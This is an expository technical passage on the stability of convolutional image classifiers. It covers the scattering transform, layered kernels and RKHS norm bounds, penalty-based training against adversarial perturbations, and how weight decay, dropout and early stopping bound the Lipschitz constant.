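### The scattering transform

Mallat's solution replaces the endless waves of Fourier analysis with wavelets, short waves that fade out on both sides. The transform uses one basic wavelet in many sizes and orientations. Small wavelets respond to high frequencies, and each wavelet's frequency band widens in proportion to its central frequency. A wavelet centred on 100 cycles might respond to everything between 70 and 140, so shifting a signal's frequency from 100 to 99 hardly changes the wavelet's response.

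Convolution with a wavelet ψ is covariant to shifts but not invariant. Averaging the result over the image would make it invariant, but the average is always zero because the wavelet's positive and negative parts cancel. The transform therefore takes the absolute value before averaging. The wavelets are complex-valued, so |x * ψ| is a smooth envelope that records how strong the wave is at each position and discards its phase. Bruna and Mallat explain that a nonlinearity that commutes with every warp, preserves length and has a gain of at most 1 must be the absolute value, apart from a constant phase.

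Averaging the envelope discards its variation. For example, if an image contains waves of 100 and 104 cycles, both within one wavelet's band, they interfere and the envelope rises and falls 4 times across the image. A second layer recovers this pattern by applying wavelets to the envelope and taking absolute values again. Repeating the step gives outputs of the form

| |x * ψ₁| * ψ₂ | * φ,

where φ is a smooth averaging window of width 2^J pixels. This is a convolutional network, but every filter is fixed in advance and nothing is learned. It also outputs averages from every layer instead of only the last. Few layers are needed. With 32-pixel windows, the averages of the image itself and of the first two layers held 98.8% of the squared length of photographs from the Caltech-101 collection.

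The gain of the whole network is at most 1. At each frequency, the squared responses of all the wavelets and the averaging window add up to at most 1, so the convolutions together cannot enlarge a change. Taking the absolute value cannot enlarge it either, since ||a| − |b|| ≤ |a − b|. Mallat also proves that, with suitable wavelets, the output has the same length as the input. Since a blank image gives an output of zero, the Lipschitz constant is then exactly 1 at any depth. The corresponding product bound for AlexNet was about 790,000.

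For a network of m layers, the response to a smooth warp satisfies

‖S(x_τ) − S(x)‖ ≤ C · m · ‖x‖ · (max |τ| / 2^J + max |∇τ|).

The first term in the brackets appears because averaging over a finite window gives only approximate invariance to shifts. For the 1% stretch, this term is 1.12/32 = 0.035 with 32-pixel windows, more than three times the second term of 0.01, and it falls to 0.009 with 128-pixel windows. Wider windows therefore give more stability but lose more information about where things are in the image.

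*On Generalizations of the Nonwindowed Scattering Transform* (2022) extends the stability result from the Euclidean norm to L^q norms with 1 < q ≤ 2. The case q = 1 remains open for general warps, and the paper conjectures that stability fails there.

Bruna and Mallat classified images by feeding the scattering coefficients to a Gaussian support vector machine and to a simpler classifier based on principal components. They reported the best results at the time on handwritten digits and textures. Scattering followed by a classifier is stable if the classifier is stable, and for the support vector machine the RKHS norm from the previous section provides the bound.

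### A kernel built in layers

In *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*, Bietti and Mairal (2017) seek stability guarantees for convolutional networks that learn their filters, as most do. They write the function as f(x) = ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩, where Φ is a fixed feature map and w is a vector containing everything learned. Φ has the layered structure of a convolutional network and handles the geometry of images.

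Each layer of Φ performs three operations.

Patch extraction collects the values in a small neighbourhood around each position. With 3 by 3 patches, each value appears in nine patches. The operation therefore divides every value by 3, the square root of nine, so that the collection of patches has the same Euclidean norm as the original map.

Kernel mapping replaces each patch z with its feature vector φ(z), for a kernel of the form

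K(z, z′) = ‖z‖ · ‖z′‖ · κ(t),

where t is the cosine of the angle between the two patches. The function κ is a power series with nonnegative coefficients, and both its value and its slope at 1 equal 1. One example is κ(t) = e^(t−1), which gives the Gaussian kernel when the patches have length 1. The feature vectors usually have infinitely many entries.

Pooling averages the feature vectors of neighbouring positions with Gaussian weights. The width σ of the average grows from layer to layer.

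None of the three operations can move two inputs further apart. Patch extraction preserves length, and an average whose weights add up to 1 has a gain of at most 1. For the kernel mapping, the condition on the slope does the work. Because the coefficients of κ are nonnegative, its slope between −1 and 1 is never more than its slope at 1, which is 1. Going left from κ(1) = 1, the function therefore falls no faster than the line t, so κ(t) ≥ t and K(z, z′) ≥ ⟨z, z′⟩. It follows that

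‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖z′‖² − 2K(z, z′) ≤ ‖z‖² + ‖z′‖² − 2⟨z, z′⟩ = ‖z − z′‖².

Two perpendicular patches of length 1, for example, are 1.41 apart before the mapping and 1.12 apart after it if κ(t) = e^(t−1).

A stack of such layers also has a gain of at most 1, so the Lipschitz constant of any function in the RKHS is at most its norm ‖f‖_H. A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels gives a similar bound. What the layers add is stability under warping. Bietti and Mairal prove that for n layers, and for warps with |∇τ| no larger than ½,

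‖Φ(x_τ) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ (C₁ · (1 + n) · max |∇τ| + C₂ · max |τ| / σₙ) · ‖x‖,

where σₙ is the width of the last average.

The proof moves the warp past the network's layers one at a time. The kernel mapping acts on each position separately, so applying the warp before or after it gives the same result. For patch extraction and pooling, the order matters slightly. Across an averaging window of width σ, the displacement varies by about σ · |∇τ|, which is a fraction |∇τ| of the window's width for any σ. Swapping the order therefore introduces an error of at most C₁ · |∇τ| per layer, and later layers cannot enlarge it because their gains are at most 1. The errors add instead of multiplying, which gives the factor 1 + n. After the warp has passed the last layer, the final averaging removes most of the effect of the remaining displacement, and the second term bounds what is left.

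C₁ grows with the cube of the patch size for images, measured relative to the resolution of the layer below. Small patches need more layers to reach the same final resolution, but they still make the first term smaller. Going from patches of size 2 to patches of size 4 halves the number of layers but multiplies C₁ by about 8, so the first term becomes roughly four times as large. Bietti and Mairal note that this fits the preference for 3 by 3 filters in modern networks.

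They also measured the distances directly, using two-layer kernels on handwritten digits. The distance between a digit and its warped copy grew almost in proportion to the size of the warp. Small warps of a 5 moved it less than the typical distance to another person's 5, which was less than the distance to other digits. Larger patches made the representation less stable, consistent with the bound. For these tests they chose a κ with a slope of 2.37 at 1 because steeper kernels tend to classify better, so even here practitioners would not pick the version with a gain of 1. With this slope, each kernel mapping can stretch distances by up to √2.37, or 1.54.

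Computing this kernel for every pair of images in a large training set is impractical. Convolutional kernel networks, which Mairal and colleagues developed earlier, approximate it by projecting each infinite-dimensional feature vector onto a finite-dimensional subspace. Projection cannot increase the distance between two vectors, so the stability bound still holds, although the projection loses some information about the image.

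### Ordinary networks inside the RKHS

The RKHS of the layered kernel contains many functions that look like convolutional networks. At a single layer, it contains

f(z) = ‖z‖ · a(⟨g, z⟩ / ‖z‖)

for any filter g and any activation function a with a suitable power series. The lengths ‖z‖ look odd, but for ReLU they cancel and leave max(0, ⟨g, z⟩), the usual unit. ReLU itself is excluded because its corner has no power series. A smoothed version qualifies, and Bietti and Mairal show that the two can be almost indistinguishable on a plot.

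Stacking these units gives a whole network inside the RKHS, and the norm of that network has an upper bound that depends only on the size of its weights. The bound can be reasonable or useless. Take two layers with κ(t) = e^(t−1), the same function as the activation, and a final weight vector of length 1. If the weights of both layers have norm 1, the bound on ‖f‖_H is 1. If they have norm 2, the bound is

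√(e^(4·e³ − 1)), or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷,

where multiplying the two norms would give 4. The true RKHS norm may be far smaller, but nobody has a practical way to compute it.

The norm also connects stability to learning. If a task includes two images that differ by a slight warp but have different labels, any function that separates them by a fixed margin must have a large norm, like the Gaussian fit to two nearby points with opposite labels. The standard guarantees of its accuracy on new images are then weaker.

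### The bound for ReLU networks

For networks with ReLU or tanh, the split into a fixed map and a learned vector is no longer available, but most of the proof still works. The learned filters and the activation take the place of the kernel mapping, and their gain, which may exceed 1, multiplies the result. Bietti and Mairal obtain

|f(x_τ) − f(x)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖W₁‖ · … · ‖Wₙ‖ · (C₁ · (1 + n) · max |∇τ| + C₂ · max |τ| / σₙ) · ‖x‖.

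The factor in brackets is the same as before. It depends on the warp, the depth, the patch sizes and the amount of pooling, all of which the designer fixes before training. The weights enter only through the product in front, where w is the weight vector of the last layer and ‖Wₖ‖ is the spectral norm of the matrix that layer k applies to each patch.

These norms are closely related to the layer gains. For the filter (−1, 2, −1), the weights have length √6. Each value appears in three patches, which multiplies this by √3 and gives 4.24, slightly above the filter's true gain of 4. The product of these norms is therefore a somewhat looser form of the product bound.

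In two dimensions, C₂ is about 5.0, so for a one-pixel shift and a last average 32 pixels wide, the bracket equals 5.0/32, or about 0.16. Regardless of the architecture, the original and shifted images are at most 2‖x‖ apart, which would give a factor of 2 instead, so pooling improves the bound about 13-fold. Training can undo this improvement by increasing the product of norms by the same factor, which takes an increase of only 29% per layer in a ten-layer network.

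Bietti and Mairal conclude that a convolutional network's RKHS norm and the product of its spectral norms are both hard to control with standard training methods. Kernel methods include the RKHS norm in the training objective. For a convolutional kernel network, penalising the length of the last layer's weight vector is enough, because the layers below have a gain of at most 1. Bietti and Mairal cite the ease with which adversarial perturbations change an ordinary trained network's output as a sign that its norm may be large. They leave open whether the training algorithm itself limits the norm to some extent.

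The theory covers an idealised network that has no biases and applies a Gaussian average before every downsampling step. It treats images as functions on an unbounded, continuous plane. It does not cover max pooling or strides without prior smoothing. The bound assumes that the input contains no detail finer than some fixed scale. As that scale shrinks, more layers are needed and the constant grows, though only logarithmically. Mallat's bound for fixed wavelets holds at all scales at once. These are all upper bounds, so a large value does not prove that a network is unstable.

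### Penalties from above and below

Bietti and colleagues trained convolutional networks with penalties on upper and lower bounds of the RKHS norm. They treated a ReLU network as if it were its smoothed counterpart in the RKHS, an approximation they supported with experimental results rather than a proof.

The norm (length) of a vector f is the largest value of ⟨f, u⟩ over all vectors u of length at most 1, so trying only some of these vectors gives a lower bound. If an input change δ has length at most 1, then Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x) does too, because Φ has a gain of at most 1. The inner product of this vector with f is f(x + δ) − f(x), so the norm of f is at least as large as the biggest change in output that such a perturbation can cause. Using this bound as a penalty means searching for an adversarial perturbation at each training step and then adjusting the weights to reduce its effect.

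Dividing the change in output by the size of the change in input, and letting the input change shrink to zero, gives the gradient penalty, the largest value of ‖∇f(x)‖. A third kind of lower bound is the largest change in output that a small deformation of the image can cause.

The upper bound is the one based on the size of the weights. It increases with the spectral norm of every layer, so one can add the squared norms to the training objective or cap each of them. For a single-output network, the quantities line up as follows:

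largest gradient at the training images ≤ L ≤ ‖f‖_H ≤ bound from the spectral norms.

Reducing the number on the right also forces down everything to its left, but reducing the number on the left need not reduce the others. In practice, the lower bound is even weaker because the search for the largest gradient or perturbation covers only the few dozen or few hundred images in the current training batch.

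The one-variable function from the first section is steep only between 1 and 1.2. With training points at 0.3, 0.7 and 0.95, the gradient penalty would register a slope of 0.5 and miss the steep section. A perturbation penalty with steps of up to 0.25 would do better, because a step from 0.95 to 1.2 crosses that section. But with training points only at 0.3 and 0.7, it would miss the steep section too. The same can happen with images, because nearly all of an image space with thousands of dimensions is far from any training image.

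Training on adversarially perturbed images, a common defence, is weaker still in this respect. It minimises the classification loss under the worst perturbation of each training image. Once the network classifies an image with a wide margin, the loss there is almost flat, so perturbing the image adds little to it. Bietti and colleagues see both an advantage and a drawback in this. The pressure towards smoothness eases automatically when the data are easy to separate, but the global norm may then grow large.

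They also prove that a small norm would limit the expected error under perturbations. For two classes, the expected error under perturbations of length up to ε is at most the share of training images with a margin below γ + 2ε‖f‖_H, plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. If ‖f‖_H is 4 and ε is 0.1, that share includes every training image with a margin below γ + 0.8. A penalty that only reduces a lower bound on the norm does not provide this guarantee.

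### Results with little training data

The penalties were first tested as a way to improve ordinary accuracy when labelled images are scarce. Bietti and colleagues trained two standard networks on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a fiftieth of the usual training set. Augmentation here means adding randomly flipped and cropped copies:

| Method | VGG-11, augmented | VGG-11, plain | ResNet-18, augmented | ResNet-18, plain |
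|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 51.3% | 44.0% | 44.9% | 37.1% |
| Training on perturbed images | 51.3% | 44.4% | 45.8% | 41.9% |
| Perturbation penalty | 51.4% | 45.1% | 48.7% | 43.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 54.8% | 46.4% | 49.0% | 45.0% |
| Cap on spectral norms | 54.1% | 46.7% | 47.1% | 37.3% |
| Gradient penalty and cap | 55.2% | 46.8% | 49.1% | 44.9% |

The gradient penalty improved on weight decay, the usual penalty on the sum of squared weights, by 2 to 8 percentage points. This is the most reliable result. When the comparison was repeated on ten random subsets, the difference was statistically significant for both networks, with and without augmentation, and for training sets of 1,000 and 5,000 images. The evidence for combining upper and lower bounds is weaker, because adding the cap to the gradient penalty gave a significant improvement in only two of those eight settings.

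The methods were tuned on 10,000 additional labelled images, which is a lot for a study of scarce data. A second round with 1,000 tuning images gave similar results. On VGG-11 without augmentation, for instance, the gradient penalty reached 46.1% and weight decay 43.4%.

With 300 handwritten digits for training, weight decay alone reached 89.3% accuracy. Adding randomly warped digits to the training set raised this to 92.4%. The perturbation penalty reached 94.2% without using any warped digits. Penalising the worst of 32 random warps of each digit gave 94.4%, and penalising both perturbations and warps gave 95.2%. The gain from combining the two fits the theory well, because perturbations and warps probe the norm in different directions and so should together give a tighter lower bound.

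The third experiment used proteins, which are chains of amino acids, instead of images. Each of the 102 tasks was to decide whether a given chain belongs to a particular family of distantly related proteins, with 100 training sequences per task. Half of the tasks served to tune the methods and the other half to compare them. On a ranking score with a maximum of 1, weight decay averaged 0.432, the perturbation penalty 0.577, the cap on spectral norms 0.583, and the penalty and cap together 0.631. Randomly altering some of the amino acids in the training sequences raised the average to 0.544 for weight decay and 0.639 for the combination, which narrowed the gap between them. Some sequences appeared in both halves, possibly with different labels, so the two sets of tasks were not fully independent.

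### Results under attack

Bietti and colleagues tested stability separately, since better accuracy on small datasets does not establish it. They trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with augmentation, varying the strength of each penalty, and attacked the networks with Euclidean perturbations found in 40 steps of gradient search. They compared the methods by plotting accuracy under attack against ordinary accuracy.

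Limiting the spectral norms alone did not produce robust networks, even though it is the only one of these strategies that controls an upper bound on the norm. This is probably because the bound is loose. A network can satisfy a moderate limit on every layer and still have a large Lipschitz constant. The constant could be even larger because the experiments measured each layer's spectral norm as the largest singular value of its filters arranged in a matrix. For 3 by 3 filters, that value can be as little as a third of the layer's true gain.

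Among the lower-bound methods, training on perturbed images and penalising the gradient of the loss worked best where ordinary accuracy was high. The perturbation penalty was more useful against large perturbations but somewhat reduced ordinary accuracy. Capping spectral norms while training on perturbed images improved robustness further, and tighter caps helped most against the strongest attacks.

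To assess local and global stability in the same networks, Bietti and colleagues computed a lower bound on each network's norm, from perturbations of 1,000 training images, and the product of its spectral norms. The gradient and perturbation penalties kept both fairly well controlled. With training on perturbed images, the product rose as the lower bound fell. They suggest this is because the network has to separate whole balls around the training images instead of single points, which may take a more complicated function. Such a network may be stable only near its training data, although on CIFAR-10 that was enough to also protect many test images.

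## What weight decay, dropout and early stopping control

Most people who train image classifiers use weight decay, dropout and early stopping rather than penalties on the RKHS norm or the Jacobian. Rosca and colleagues list all three among the methods that encourage smoothness, although their inventors usually presented them as ways to improve accuracy on new data. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) points out that weight decay and dropout act on the weights, and that deep learning rarely uses the classical penalties on a function's derivatives. Each of the three limits how fast the function can vary in some simple models, but in a deep convolutional network that limit becomes very loose or disappears.

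### Weight decay and the product of layer norms

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step:

w ← (1 − ηλ) · w − η · ∇loss(w).

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and λ is the decay strength. With plain gradient descent, weight decay is the same as adding λ/2 times the sum of squared weights to the training loss. The two differ for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient separately for each weight. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, found that shrinking the weights directly gave better test accuracy than adding the penalty wherever the two differed.

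The sum of squared weights in a fully connected layer is the squared Frobenius norm of its matrix, which is never smaller than the squared spectral norm. Let S be the total over K layers. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the product of K positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are all equal, so

‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖ ≤ (S/K)^(K/2).

If the squared weights of a ten-layer network sum to 100, the product of the layers' norms can be as large as 100,000. A network reaches this limit if each layer has a single nonzero weight of √10 and these weights form one path through the network. Its output is then 100,000 · max(0, x₁).

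The weight decay penalty on a steep function falls as the network gets deeper. A chain of K layers can reach a slope of s with a sum of squared weights of K · s^(2/K). For a slope of 100,000, that sum is 200,000 with two layers but only 100 with ten. Doubling the slope doubles the sum in the two-layer network and raises it by 15% in the ten-layer one. The squared RKHS norm, by comparison, quadruples when the function doubles.

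Convolution loosens the limit further because it uses each weight at many positions. If every weight in a 3 by 3 filter is √10/3, the squared weights sum to 10, but the filter multiplies a constant image by 3√10. Ten such layers have the same total sum of squares, 100, and multiply the image by 90⁵, or about 5.9 billion.

Making the sum of squared Frobenius norms small enough to give a useful bound would severely restrict the network. An orthogonal 64 by 64 matrix preserves every length, so its gain is 1, but its squared Frobenius norm is 64. Ten such layers have a total of 640 and a product bound of 1. For that total, the inequality guarantees only that the product is at most 64⁵, about a billion. Weight decay penalises a layer for passing on many directions as well as for stretching one of them strongly. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues,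 2025) explains that weight decay shrinks all singular values by the same proportion.

Whether weight decay limits a layer's spectral norm depends on the optimiser. Muon, a recent optimiser, makes updates whose spectral norm is at most the learning rate η. With weight decay λ, a layer of norm m therefore has norm at most (1 − ηλ)m + η after one step. This equals m when m = 1/λ, so with λ = 0.1, a layer that starts below a norm of 10 cannot exceed it. AdamW, the version of Adam that shrinks the weights directly, gives no such guarantee because the spectral norm of its updates has no fixed limit.

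Newhouse and colleagues trained 1,600 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and found that weight decay with Muon achieved a lower loss at a lower product bound than weight decay with AdamW. They also compared two networks with about 45% accuracy, one trained with AdamW and weight decay, which had a product bound of 7,618.8, and one trained with Muon and a cap on singular values, which had a bound of 15.2. The Muon network lost accuracy more slowly as adversarial perturbations grew. The two networks differ in both optimiser and constraint, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of weight decay.

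### The variation norm of a two-layer network

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no normalisation, weight decay penalises a genuine norm of the function. Write the network as

f(x) = Σₖ aₖ · max(0, wₖ · x + bₖ),

and apply decay to aₖ and wₖ but not to the biases. Among the rescaled versions of a unit that give the same function, ½(aₖ² + ‖wₖ‖²) is smallest when |aₖ| = ‖wₖ‖, and it then equals |aₖ| · ‖wₖ‖. Minimising the sum of squared weights for a given function is therefore the same as minimising

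Σₖ |aₖ| · ‖wₖ‖.

The smallest value of this sum over all networks that compute f, of any width, is the variation norm of f. It bounds the slope because the gradient at any input is the sum of aₖwₖ over the active units, and this sum cannot be longer than the sum of the individual lengths. So

L ≤ variation norm of f ≤ ½ · (sum of squared weights).

The one-variable function from the first section has a variation norm of 0.5 + 3.5 + 3.5 = 7.5 and a Lipschitz constant of 4. No other set of units gives a smaller norm, because a unit can change the slope by at most |aₖ| · |wₖ| and the slope changes by 7.5 in total. The gap between the two can be much larger. A zigzag that alternates between slopes of 1 and −1 has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but each turn adds 2 to its norm, so 100 turns add 200.

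The variation norm is not an RKHS norm. Bartolucci and colleagues show this by treating a very wide hidden layer as an integral, in which a density p(θ) gives the output weight of the units with parameters θ. Measuring the function by the square root of ∫p² gives an RKHS. The variation norm uses ∫|p| instead, which gives a larger Banach space with no inner product. A density of 1/h on an interval of width h approximates a single unit with an output weight of 1. As h shrinks, the integral of |p| stays at 1, but the square root of ∫p² is 1/√h, which grows without limit. A network with finitely many units therefore has a finite variation norm, although its RKHS norm can be infinite.

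Bartolucci and colleagues prove a representer theorem for such Banach spaces, which implies that a finite network can minimise the error plus the norm penalty. Unlike the theorem for kernel ridge regression, it doesn't reduce training to a linear system. The objective is not convex in the weights, so gradient descent may end at a network with a larger norm than necessary.

### Batch normalisation and the scale of the weights

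Convolutional networks often apply batch normalisation after each convolution, which cancels the effect of weight decay on the function. Multiplying the convolution's weights by a positive number α also multiplies its outputs, their mean and their standard deviation by α. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives the same result as before, apart from the effect of the small constant ε in the denominator. The sum of squared weights can thus shrink almost to zero without changing the function.

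When batch normalization follows a convolution, shrinking the convolution's weights does not change the bound on the two layers' combined gain. Suppose the convolution has a gain of 4, its output has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the learned scale γ is 1. The bound for the two layers together is 4/0.5 = 8. Dividing the weights by 10 lowers the convolution's gain to 0.4 and the standard deviation to 0.05, so the bound is still 0.4/0.05 = 8.

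Weight decay still affects training by changing the effective step size. Because the loss is the same for w and αw, the gradient at αw is 1/α times the gradient at w. Halving the weights therefore doubles the length of each step, which rotates the shorter weight vector through about four times the angle. The effective learning rate is thus proportional to η/‖w‖². Moving along w does not change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to w. Without decay, every step therefore makes w longer and slows later learning. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, concluded that the penalty has no regularising effect in networks with normalisation except through the learning rate.

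Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation on ResNet-32. Weight decay raised the network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 73.6% to 77.7%. Without decay, the effective learning rate in the first layer fell about tenfold over the first 50 epochs, whereas with decay it stayed roughly constant between scheduled reductions. Most of the accuracy gain came from applying decay to the convolutional layers, where it cannot constrain the function. Applying it to the last layer, the only one without batch normalisation, made no apparent difference.

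They then trained a network without decay and rescaled its weights after each pass to match the norms from the run with decay. The rescaling itself changed no predictions, but it produced almost all of the accuracy gain from decay. *Norm matters* (2018) reports a similar result for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, where adjusting the learning rate alone matched the accuracy of training with decay.

Decay can also apply to batch normalisation's learned scale γ and shift β. In a plain chain of layers, the next normalisation cancels any scaling of both by the same factor too. In a residual network, γ and β affect how much each block contributes relative to its shortcut. This fits with *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019), which found that decay on γ and β helps only in architectures with particular connections, such as residual networks, and only when the model already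 overfits.

Weight decay is more directly linked to sensitivity when the optimiser is K-FAC, which uses estimates of curvature. Zhang and colleagues show that, for a linear network and one version of K-FAC, weight decay is equivalent to penalising the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. A linear network has the same Jacobian at every input, so this penalty limits its Lipschitz constant. In nonlinear classifiers trained with K-FAC, weight decay significantly reduced the Jacobian norm. It also raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of VGG-16 without batch normalisation from 83.9% to 89.8%, compared with a rise from 83.2% to 84.9% under ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

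*Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (2026) finds that weight decay slows the growth of sharpness, the curvature of the loss as the weights change. Claims that weight decay stabilises training are therefore different from claims about stability to input changes, since a network with low sharpness can still respond strongly to a small change in the image.

### Measured effects of weight decay

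Szegedy and colleagues varied weight decay directly in three linear classifiers of handwritten digits. The distortion in the table is the average root-mean-square change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, needed to make a model misclassify every training image:

| Model | Decay λ | Test error | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear | 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear | 1 | 20% | 0.14 |
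| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.00001 or less | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.00001 or less | 1.54% | 0.065 |

Increasing the decay 10,000-fold made the linear classifier 2.3 times as hard to fool, but multiplied its test error by 2.7. Shrinking all its weights and biases by the same factor would not move its decision boundaries, so the weights must also have changed direction. A linear classifier is the most favourable case for weight decay because it has no further layers to multiply its gain. The deep networks in the table used too little decay, and too narrow a range of values, to show whether decay would have the same effect on them.

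Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-20, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of weight decay. The largest Jacobian norm at the training images, a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, fell as decay increased, with some noise. This is direct evidence that decay can reduce sensitivity near the data even with batch normalisation. It does not show how much of the reduction came from smaller scores, which would also shrink the margin and leave the predictions no more stable. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) reports that, in three deep architectures trained on CIFAR-10, weight decay stopped a norm of the model from rising steadily during training.

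### Dropout as a ridge penalty

During training, dropout sets each unit in a layer to zero with probability p, with a new random draw for each example. In one common version, it also divides the remaining values by 1 − p so that each unit's average value stays the same. At test time, all units are active.

Linear regression reveals what this penalises. Replace each input xⱼ by a random value x̃ⱼ that is 0 with probability p and xⱼ/(1 − p) otherwise. Its mean is xⱼ and its variance is xⱼ² · p/(1 − p). The deletions are independent, so their variances add up, and the expected squared error for one example is

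E(y − w · x̃)² = (y − w · x)² + (p/(1 − p)) · Σⱼ wⱼ²xⱼ².

Summing over n examples gives the ordinary squared error plus

(p/(1 − p)) · Σⱼ wⱼ² · (Σᵢ xᵢⱼ²).

For a linear model, dropout adds a ridge penalty in which the data determine how heavily each weight counts. If every input has a mean square of 1, the penalty is np/(1 − p) times ‖w‖², or n‖w‖² when p = ½. Since ‖w‖ is the Lipschitz constant L of a linear function, dropout then limits L exactly as ridge regression does.

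The limit on L is weaker when inputs differ in scale. A weight of 100 on a pixel whose values are around 0.01 adds no more to the penalty than a weight of 1 on a pixel whose values are around 1. A pixel that is black in every training image adds nothing to the penalty, however large its weight, but an adversary can still change it.

Dropout also averages over random deletions, whereas an adversary coordinates its changes. Consider a linear function of a CIFAR-10 image in which all 3,072 weights equal c and all pixel values are ½. Random deletion with p = ½ makes large changes to individual pixel values, but these mostly cancel, so the output typically changes by 27.7c. Raising every pixel value by three steps out of 255, which a viewer would hardly notice, changes the output by 36c.

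Dropout usually acts on hidden units. If the layers below are fixed and the loss is the squared error, the same derivation applies to the last layer, with the hidden values hⱼ(x) in place of the inputs. The penalty depends on the products wⱼhⱼ(x) at the training examples and contains no derivative of hⱼ. Two units with equal weights and the same values at those examples therefore incur the same penalty, even if one changes much faster between the examples. For other losses, or when all the layers train together, the ridge formula is only an approximation.

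The one-variable function from the first section shows the gap. With training points at 0.3 and 0.7, the two units that create the steep section between 1 and 1.2 are inactive. Deleting them doesn't change the output at either point, so dropout adds no penalty for them, whereas weight decay would penalize their weights in full.

### Measured effects of dropout

Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, measured the layer norms of VGG-19 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They used the original dropout, which leaves the remaining units unscaled during training and multiplies the weights by 1 − p at test time. Comparisons of these norms have to include this factor, because omitting it with p = ½ in ten layers would overstate the product bound 1,024-fold.

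After this correction, dropout lowered the norms of nearly all layers under two of the three distances tested (the maximum norm and the sum of absolute values). Norms were much smaller still in the networks where Gouk and colleagues capped each layer's norm during training. Even with the cap, the guarantee was loose, because a limit of 4 per layer allows a product bound of up to 4¹⁹, about 275 billion, for 19 layers.

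They also compared accuracy on unperturbed images, using a cap on Euclidean gains:

| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 88.4% | 56.1% |
| Dropout | 89.6% | 53.5% |
| Cap on layer gains | 89.0% | 57.5% |
| Dropout and cap | 89.7% | 58.2% |

Gouk and colleagues take the gains from combining the methods as a sign that dropout and the Lipschitz cap do different things. On CIFAR-100, adding the cap to dropout raised accuracy by 4.7 points, which supports this interpretation. On CIFAR-10, it made almost no difference.

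Khromov and Singh tested dropout in ResNet-20 the same way they tested weight decay. They placed dropout before each residual block and before the last layer. As with weight decay, the largest Jacobian norm at the training images fell as dropout increased. In both tests, they measured the norm only at the training images and did not relate it to the margin.

AlexNet was trained with both dropout and weight decay, but they did not make it stable. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for it, and the average distortion across 64 of them was 0.0065, less than two steps on the 255-step pixel scale. The two methods may still have reduced the network's sensitivity, but measuring by how much would require a matching network trained without them.

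### Early stopping as a spectral filter

Early stopping ends training before the loss on the training data reaches its minimum, usually when accuracy on separate validation data stops improving. For kernel regression, one can calculate exactly how the early-stopped solution differs from the fully trained one.

Start from f = 0 and reduce half the sum of squared errors by gradient descent in the RKHS. Each step adds a bump at every training point, in proportion to the remaining error there:

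f ← f + η · Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) · k(·, xᵢ).

Split the labels into components along the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix. For a component with eigenvalue μ, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ημ. After t steps, the fitted share of that component is

g = 1 − (1 − ημ)^t,

compared with μ/(μ + λ) for kernel ridge regression. If η is small enough that ημ ≤ 1 for every eigenvalue, both formulas fit components with large eigenvalues first and hold back those with small ones. The two filters roughly agree when λ = 1/(ηt), so training for longer is like using a weaker penalty.

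A component of length c contributes c²g²/μ to the squared RKHS norm. Since g is at most 1 and also at most ημt, g²/μ is at most ηt. Adding up the components gives

‖f‖_H ≤ √(ηt) · ‖y‖,

where y is the vector of labels. For a Gaussian kernel of width s, the Lipschitz constant is therefore at most √(ηt) · ‖y‖ / s. Linear regression is the special case k(x, z) = x · z, in which the norm is the length of the weight vector and equals the Lipschitz constant.

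The earlier example of two points 0.1s apart illustrates the filter. Labels of the same sign correspond to an eigenvalue of 1.995 and labels of opposite sign to one of 0.005. With η = 0.5, a single step fits the first pattern to within 0.3%. The second takes far longer:

| Steps | Fitted values, opposite labels | RKHS norm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±0.05 | 0.98 |
| 200 | ±0.39 | 7.9 |
| 2,000 | ±0.99 | 19.9 |

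At 20 steps, 1/(ηt) is 0.1, and ridge regression with λ = 0.1 gave almost the same fitted values as stopping there, with a norm of 0.95. Like the ridge penalty, early stopping leaves the boundary halfway between the points, so in this example it lowers the slope without increasing the certified radius.

### Early stopping when the features change

The calculation above relies on a fixed kernel. A network that learns features changes its kernel as it trains. The smallest example is f(x) = a · b · x, with two trainable weights and a single training point, x = 1 with the label 4. For very small steps, gradient descent changes the product ab at the rate

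(a² + b²) · (4 − ab).

In kernel regression the first factor would be constant. Here it is 0.02 if both weights start at 0.1, and it rises to 8 when both weights equal 2 and the fit is exact. If time is measured as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, the product reaches half its target at a time of about 0.75. With the factor fixed at 0.02, it would take until about 35. A limit on training time calculated from the initial kernel therefore does not limit the final slope as it would in kernel regression. Even when a ReLU network is so wide that its neural tangent kernel hardly changes, that kernel gives only a Hölder bound, as described earlier.

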